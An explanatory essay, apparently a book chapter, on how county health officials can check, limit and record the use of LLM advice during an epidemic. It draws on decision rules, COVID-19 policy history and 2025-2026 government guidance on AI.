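The Inquiry had hindsight, and its view of late 2021 shows how hard such judgements are. Governments took a risk with Omicron and avoided another lockdown, but the Inquiry said the results would have been disastrous if the variant had been as severe as earlier ones. More than 30,000 people in the UK still died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022.

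The warnings that governments acted on too late in 2020 rested mainly on hospital capacity and the growth in infections, which advisers could measure fairly early. The least reliable claims were about how high a wave would rise many weeks later. An official could reasonably have acted on the growth while ignoring the figure of 4,000 deaths. Growth alone was not enough to guide decisions about Omicron. By mid-December 2021 the variant was clearly spreading extremely fast, but on 23 December SAGE saw one study that estimated the risk of hospitalisation at about 20% of Delta's and another that estimated it at 65% to 89%.

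## Deciding with advice that is only partly checked

The UK government had to decide about Omicron before anyone knew which of those estimates was right. An official who checks an AI's advice will usually be in a similar position, with some claims corrected and others still unresolved when the decision is due. The official then needs to know how likely the harm must be to justify acting, and a rough probability is often enough.

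### When acting is worth the cost

Weather forecasters use a simple rule for such decisions, called the cost-loss rule. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, take it when:

```
probability of the harm > C / L
```

Suppose a surge ward would cost the invented county $2 million and, if the hospitals ran out of beds, would prevent harm that officials value at $5 million. The ward is worth building if the chance of a shortage is above 2/5, or 0.4. The AI estimates that the chance of a shortage next month is 0.7. The ward would then prevent an expected 0.7 × $5 million = $3.5 million of harm, which is more than it would cost, so building it looks worthwhile.

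The county has no record of its own for checking the 0.7. But suppose the state health agency has logged the same AI's forecasts of bed shortages for two winters. The AI gave a probability close to 0.7 on 30 occasions, and a shortage followed nine times, a rate of 0.30 (95% interval about 0.17 to 0.48). If the AI's 0.7 were accurate, the chance of nine or fewer shortages would be less than 1 in 100,000, so the officer should stop using that figure.

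The record isn't enough to decide whether to build the ward, though. The best estimate is below the threshold of 0.4, but the interval extends above it. If shortages followed 40% of such forecasts, a record at least this poor would still occur about 18% of the time. The uncertainty is also larger than the interval shows, because many of the 30 forecasts may come from the same few waves, and none concerned this virus.

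The officer could ask the epidemiologist for a separate estimate, or check whether the AI did better at the start of a wave. Looking for a cheaper first step may be more useful. Suppose the county can reserve nurses and equipment for $300,000, which counts towards the cost of the ward, and decide a week later whether to build it. By then, hospital counts will predict 80% of coming shortages, and give a false alarm in 20% of cases where no shortage is coming. The officer builds the ward only if they predict a shortage. The table gives the expected cost of each choice in millions of dollars.

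| Chance of a shortage | Do nothing | Build now | Reserve, then decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.17 | 0.85 | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.48 | 2.40 | 2.00 | 1.61 |
| 0.70 (the AI's figure) | 3.50 | 2.00 | 2.05 |

Reserving is the cheapest choice if the chance of a shortage is between about 0.21 and 0.67, so the officer can decide today without knowing the exact probability.

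This works only if a ward started next week would still open in time. If the delay meant the ward prevented only $3 million of the harm, reserving would not be the cheapest choice in any row, and the officer would have to choose between building now and doing nothing. At the best estimate of 0.30, doing nothing is the better choice. But if officials valued the harm of a shortage at $7 million instead of $5 million, the threshold would fall to 0.29 and building would be better at the same estimate. The choice then depends on how officials value that harm, which no further check of the AI can settle.

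If the action is cheap and easy to reverse, the officer may not need to check further. Putting extra nurses on call might cost $50,000 and prevent $1 million of harm, which gives a threshold probability of 0.05. The AI's figure and the whole interval from its record are above that, so the officer can go ahead.

The rule is harder to apply to closing schools, because the size of the loss prevented depends on the unchecked claim about transmission. The officer can instead use the rule in reverse, to work out how much harm a closure would have to prevent. A four-week closure would cost $48 million in lost work. If the chance of a shortage is 0.30, the closure would have to prevent at least $160 million of harm in a shortage to be worth that cost. Counting the lost schooling would raise that figure. Officials may find it easier to judge whether a closure could prevent that much harm than whether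 the LLM's recommendation sounds right.

### What two hours, two days and two weeks allow

An agency can decide before an outbreak how much checking each use of AI advice requires. The first step is always to split the advice into separate claims.

| Time | What staff can do | What the advice may then be used for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two hours | Call the hospitals, redo the sums, open the sources that the recommendation depends on, ask the same question 20 times | To raise a question, such as whether there are enough beds |
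| Two days | Get an estimate from an epidemiologist who hasn't seen the AI's answer, search for opposing evidence, work out the costs with schools and employers | To support a step that the county can reverse, such as reserving nurses |
| Two weeks | Test the AI on simulated outbreaks, score its first live forecasts, have outside experts review the claimed effect of the policy | To count as one piece of evidence for a major step, such as closing schools |

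These limits apply only to the AI's advice. The officer can still close the schools within two hours if the hospital counts are bad enough, but the LLM's recommendation shouldn't be among the reasons. Two weeks is also too short to build a useful record of live forecasts, so an agency that wants one has to start running the AI in parallel before the outbreak.

*Recalibrating the notion of modelling for policymaking during pandemics* (Teerawattananon, KC and colleagues, 2022) offers a precedent for adjusting standards to the time available. It proposed minimum, acceptable and ideal standards for reporting a model's results, based on surveys and consultations with modellers, funders and officials from low- and middle-income countries. Under this proposal, officials could rely on a report that met the minimum standard for an urgent decision, such as closing a border, but should ask for at least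 the acceptable standard if the decision could wait, as with reopening schools. Modellers would also commit to improving their reports over time.

This scheme sets the standard by urgency, while the table above sets it by how hard a step is to reverse. The two conflict over border closures, which can be both urgent and very costly. An official who has to close a border on weak evidence can say publicly that the evidence is weak and limit the closure to a week or two while staff finish the checks.

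*A framework for considering the utility of models when facing tough decisions* (Thompson, McClure and colleagues, 2022) offers officials a checklist for a "rapid appraisal" of a model in a crisis. Some items would work well for AI, such as whether the model's authors can explain what it leaves out and what it should not be used for. But the checklist also includes whether the model "looks and sounds credible to a naïve audience" and appeals to common sense. This is again a plausibility check, which a fluent LLM would pass easily.

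### Does checking cost lives?

The obvious objection is that people die while officials check. Thompson and colleagues quote Michael Ryan, who directed the World Health Organization's emergencies programme and made a similar point early in the pandemic: "If you need to be right before you move, you will never win."

England in March 2020 shows how much delay can matter. Birch (2021), in *Science and policy in extremis*, cites later modelling that estimated 20,000 to 28,000 people had been infected by 2 March, and 1.9 to 2.3 million by 23 March. These estimates imply that infections doubled about every three to three and a half days. The next table shows how much an epidemic grows during each period of checking, at roughly that speed and at the county's.

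| Time spent checking | Doubling every 3.5 days | Doubling every 13.6 days, as in the county |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two hours | 2% | 0.4% |
| Two days | 49% | 11% |
| Two weeks | 16 times as large | Twice as large |

The objection holds for a two-week delay, because no check could justify doing nothing for that long in an epidemic as fast as England's. But a two-hour delay does little harm, and two hours was enough to show that the LLM had the county's doubling time wrong by a factor of almost two. While some staff check, others can also prepare, for example by calling in nurses or warning parents that schools might close.

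Birch's account also suggests that too little checking contributed to the delay in England. SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, assumed that each case infected 2.4 others, that surveillance would detect the epidemic 9 to 11 weeks before its peak, and that restrictions could last only 13 to 17 weeks. Together, these assumptions made waiting seem best. Yet *The Lancet* had published an estimate of 2.7 infections per case in January, and researchers at Los Alamos had estimated 4.7 to 6.6 in February. Comparing SAGE's figure of 2.4 with those estimates would have taken an afternoon and might have led to earlier action.

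An official who resolves to be cautious could still end up either supporting or opposing the strictest measures, because it isn't always clear which choice is the cautious one. Between 5 and 16 March, SAGE advised against the strictest measures because it feared that suppressing the virus in spring would cause a worse wave in autumn. Birch points out that this advice, too, was an attempt to avoid the worst case.

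The objection is still a good reason to set a deadline for checking, since the checkers can always find something else to look into. At the deadline, the officer decides using what the checkers have found and treats the remaining claims as unchecked.

### Who asks, who checks and who decides

The AQuA Book's *Roles and the analytical lifecycle*, a draft chapter of the UK government's guide to producing sound analysis, separates three roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis and accepts it as fit for purpose, an analyst does the work, and an assurer reviews it. *Proportionality*, another draft chapter, requires the assurer to be independent of the analyst, and requires more assurance the more important the analysis is.

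An LLM can't be the analyst in this sense, because nobody can hold it responsible for the result. In the county, the staff member who runs the LLM is the analyst and is responsible for what it produces. The officer decides what the question is about, and someone who doesn't know the officer's preference writes it. A third person checks the answer. A small health department may not have a third person available, but two neighbouring counties could agree to check each other's advice.

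Weighing lost schooling against hospital beds is a separate job for people who answer to the public, such as the county's elected board, after they have heard from schools, parents and employers. Whoever has the legal power to close the schools then makes the decision and signs it. If that is the health officer, the officer should sign for the value judgement too, so that nobody can later attribute it to the AI.

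The people who make the decision also shouldn't set the estimates it depends on. In summer 2020, UK advisers drew up a new "reasonable worst-case scenario" and agreed it with ministers. It assumed that unspecified measures in mid-September would stop infections from growing. The government didn't take effective measures then, and cases rose throughout October. Birch concludes that politicians can tell modellers which measures they are willing to take, but shouldn't dictate how well those measures will work. Likewise, a health officer shouldn't tell staff to "assume the closure works" before they put the question to an LLM.

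### How far advisers should recommend a policy

Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, distinguishes two kinds of scientific advice. "Normatively light" advice sets out what each option would probably do, without endorsing any. "Normatively heavy" advice recommends one. A recommendation to close schools includes a judgement that full hospitals would be worse than lost schooling, and scientists have no special authority to make that judgement.

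Birch calls the result an "accountability gap". Voters can't remove the advisers, and the politicians can say that they only followed the science, as British ministers did. Advisers should therefore normally keep their advice light. Birch allows an exception in a grave emergency, if three conditions hold:

- The adviser has good grounds to believe that one action is the best available way to avert a terrible outcome.
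- Simply describing the options would not reliably lead the government to take that action.
- The outcome would be bad enough to outweigh the adviser's usual duty to leave the choice to elected politicians.

Birch thinks British advisers met these conditions between 16 and 18 March 2020, when they called for much stricter measures, including school closures. They arguably met them again on 21 September, when SAGE gave the government a shortlist of five measures. The government adopted only one, advising people to work from home. Birch argues that a clear recommendation to adopt all five would have been harder to evade. This is plausible, but nobody can know whether ministers would have followed such a recommendation.

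The first condition is the weak point. On 5 March, SAGE had endorsed the milder strategy, sincerely believing it would avoid a worse disaster. Birch says this belief was unjustified because SAGE had considered too few options. But the advisers didn't see that at the time, so they could have used the exception to push for the wrong policy. Other philosophers doubt that the modelling justified the advice of 16 March either. Someone other than the adviser should therefore judge whether the first condition holds, even if there is only an hour to decide.

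Birch's argument about human advisers is also a strong reason not to let an LLM recommend policy. An LLM will give heavy advice whether or not there is an emergency, because people ask it what they should do. In the third week of an outbreak, nobody can show that its recommendation meets the first condition. Staff can rewrite "close all schools" as light advice before the officer sees it: "If the aim is to keep the number of patients below 250, a closure may help, but estimates of its effect range from 5% to 30%. If the aim is to protect schooling, the county could open more beds first." If the emergency is grave enough, the epidemiologist can still recommend a closure outright, under their own name.

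Birch thinks advisers who do recommend a policy should describe the circumstances in which following it would lead to "serious regret", and how likely those are. The county would regret closing its schools if children turned out to play little part in spreading the virus, or keeping them open if growth sped up before the extra beds were ready.

### What to write down

A decision record lets people check later what the AI contributed. For the surge ward, it could fit on one page.

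| Entry | In the county's case |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Reserve nurses and equipment for $300,000; decide on the ward next Monday |
| Options rejected | Build now; do nothing |
| What the AI contributed | It gave a 70% chance of a shortage; the officer used 30%, from its past record |
| Not checked | Whether that record applies to a new virus |
| Value judgement | The county board valued the harm of a shortage at $5 million |
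| Cause for regret | The nurses turn out to be needed elsewhere, or growth speeds up before Monday |
| Expires | Monday at noon |
| Signed | The health officer |

Staff attach the saved exchange with the AI, as they do for its forecasts. They should do this even for informal questions to a chatbot, which can otherwise leave no trace. Under the US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a federal agency's reliance on an AI's output in making a decision counts towards making that output an official record. But rough notes that nobody circulates or relies on are not records, and an answer that stays on a company's platform, such as ChatGPT, may not be one either (guidance reported in Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). An official could read a chatbot's answer on a phone, be persuaded by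 it and save nothing. The county can prevent this with a stricter rule that anyone who consults an AI about the decision must save the exchange.

### Expiry, withdrawal and fallback

Advice about an epidemic should have an expiry date, which can depend on how fast the epidemic is growing. The number of patients in the county rises by 43% a week, so a week is a reasonable limit. If patients doubled every 3.5 days, the same growth would take less than two days, and the advice should expire within that time. The record should also state what happens if nobody renews the decision. For example, a school closure could end automatically, so that officials need new evidence to extend it.

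Some events should end the use of the advice before it expires:

- Two of the last four weekly outcomes fell outside the AI's 95% intervals.
- Staff find that a source behind an important claim doesn't exist or doesn't support it.
- The company replaces the model.
- A new variant appears, or an assumption listed in the record fails.

If the intervals are well calibrated and misses are independent, the first of these would happen by chance in only 1.4% of four-week periods. An AI whose intervals contain only half of the outcomes would trigger it within the first four weeks 69% of the time. In practice, misses tend to cluster, so the false alarm rate will be somewhat higher than 1.4%. A false alarm does little harm, because the county only goes back to planning without the AI for a while.

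Withdrawing the advice doesn't automatically reverse the decisions based on it. Staff can use the records to find those decisions, then ask whether each would still make sense without the AI's advice. Reserving the nurses probably would, because the hospital counts were rising anyway.

The county also needs a rule that works when the AI is unavailable or no longer trusted. Suppose the ward takes ten days to open. At the current growth rate, 150 patients would become 250 in that time, so the county could start building when there are 150 patients. Staff would recalculate this threshold every week. If the number of patients began doubling every seven days, the threshold would fall to 93. The rule needs only a daily patient count and a spreadsheet, and staff should keep it running while the AI works so that it is ready when they need it.

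### What the rules required in late 2026

Agencies had some official rules to draw on in late 2026, but most were written for other uses of AI. The main US federal rules are in an Office of Management and Budget memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on things such as health, safety or civil rights, even if a person makes the final decision.

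Before using such AI, a federal agency has to test it and assess its likely impact. An agency that can't see how the AI works can test it by asking it questions and observing the answers. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI reviews the assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk. The agency then has to monitor the AI, train the people who use it and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe. It must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't meet the requirements.

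Many of these steps would suit an AI that advises on epidemics, but the rules may not apply to it. An agency can say that the AI was only one of several inputs and therefore not a principal basis for the decision. An agency that sensibly limits the AI's role may then no longer have to test it, which is an awkward incentive. The rules also have exceptions that could matter most in an emergency. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, and can exempt a small, short pilot by approving it.

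The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes CDC, published its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* in 2025. Its divisions had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact AI or stop using it. The plan requires its AI board to meet only twice a year, too seldom to approve a new tool during an outbreak. In September 2025, the department was still writing its policy on generative AI, which includes chatbots.

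Few of the department's AI uses face the stricter rules. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reported that HHS had classed two of nearly 450 uses as high-impact, neither in full operation, and had ruled out 13 others that the memo presumes to be high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology questioned whether the department was using the words "a principal basis" to avoid safeguards. HHS published only short explanations, so it is hard to tell. The high-impact category was still in use in August 2026, when the federal personnel agency advised that some uses of AI in hiring probably fell outside it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

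The UK's guidance fits advice to officials better, because it applies to analysis in general. The second edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The Aqua Book* (2025), came out in July 2025. According to *How we wrote the AQuA book* (2025), a blog post by the Government Actuary's Department, the new edition sets out who is responsible for what at each stage, and has new sections on uncertainty and "black box" models, whose workings users can't inspect. The AQuA Book's draft *Introduction* addresses anyone who commissions, uses, carries out or assures analysis. It notes that the government's standard for analysis says the guidance "should be followed", but in that standard, *Government Functional Standard GovS 010, Analysis*, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement.

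The World Health Organization published guidance in 2024 on large multimodal models, AI systems that can process text, images and other data. The guidance recommends independent audits after a model is released. It discusses five uses: clinical care, use by patients, office work, medical education, and research including drug development. Advising officials on epidemic policy isn't one of them, but the audit recommendations could apply there.

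The closest match is a proposal by Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues, who divide the use of AI in a public health emergency into six phases, from defining the problem to evaluating the AI afterwards. Under their proposal, officials make the final decision, experts check outputs before high-stakes decisions, and the agency sets out in advance how to override the AI and when to retire it. In their invented example, a flu model underestimates a more severe strain, and human reviewers notice within 48 hours. Nobody has shown that real reviewers would be that quick. Campbell and colleagues also caution that formal rules for AI don't automatically improve outcomes.

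| Guidance | Who has to follow it | Does it cover AI advice to officials? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US federal memo | Federal agencies | Only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision |
| HHS plan | The department's divisions, including CDC | The same test applies |
| UK Aqua Book | UK government, as a strong recommendation | Yes, as a form of analysis |
| WHO guidance | Nobody; it makes recommendations | Not among its five main uses |
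| Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues' proposal | Nobody | Yes |

None of this binds a US county, though state rules might. Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues report that at least 30 states have issued guidance on how their agencies use AI, and Maryland requires its agencies to list and assess high-risk systems. Those rules may not last, because an executive order of December 2025 allows the federal government to challenge state AI laws and withhold money from states that keep them. A county that wants AI advice checked in the next outbreak would be safer writing the requirement into its own emergency plan.
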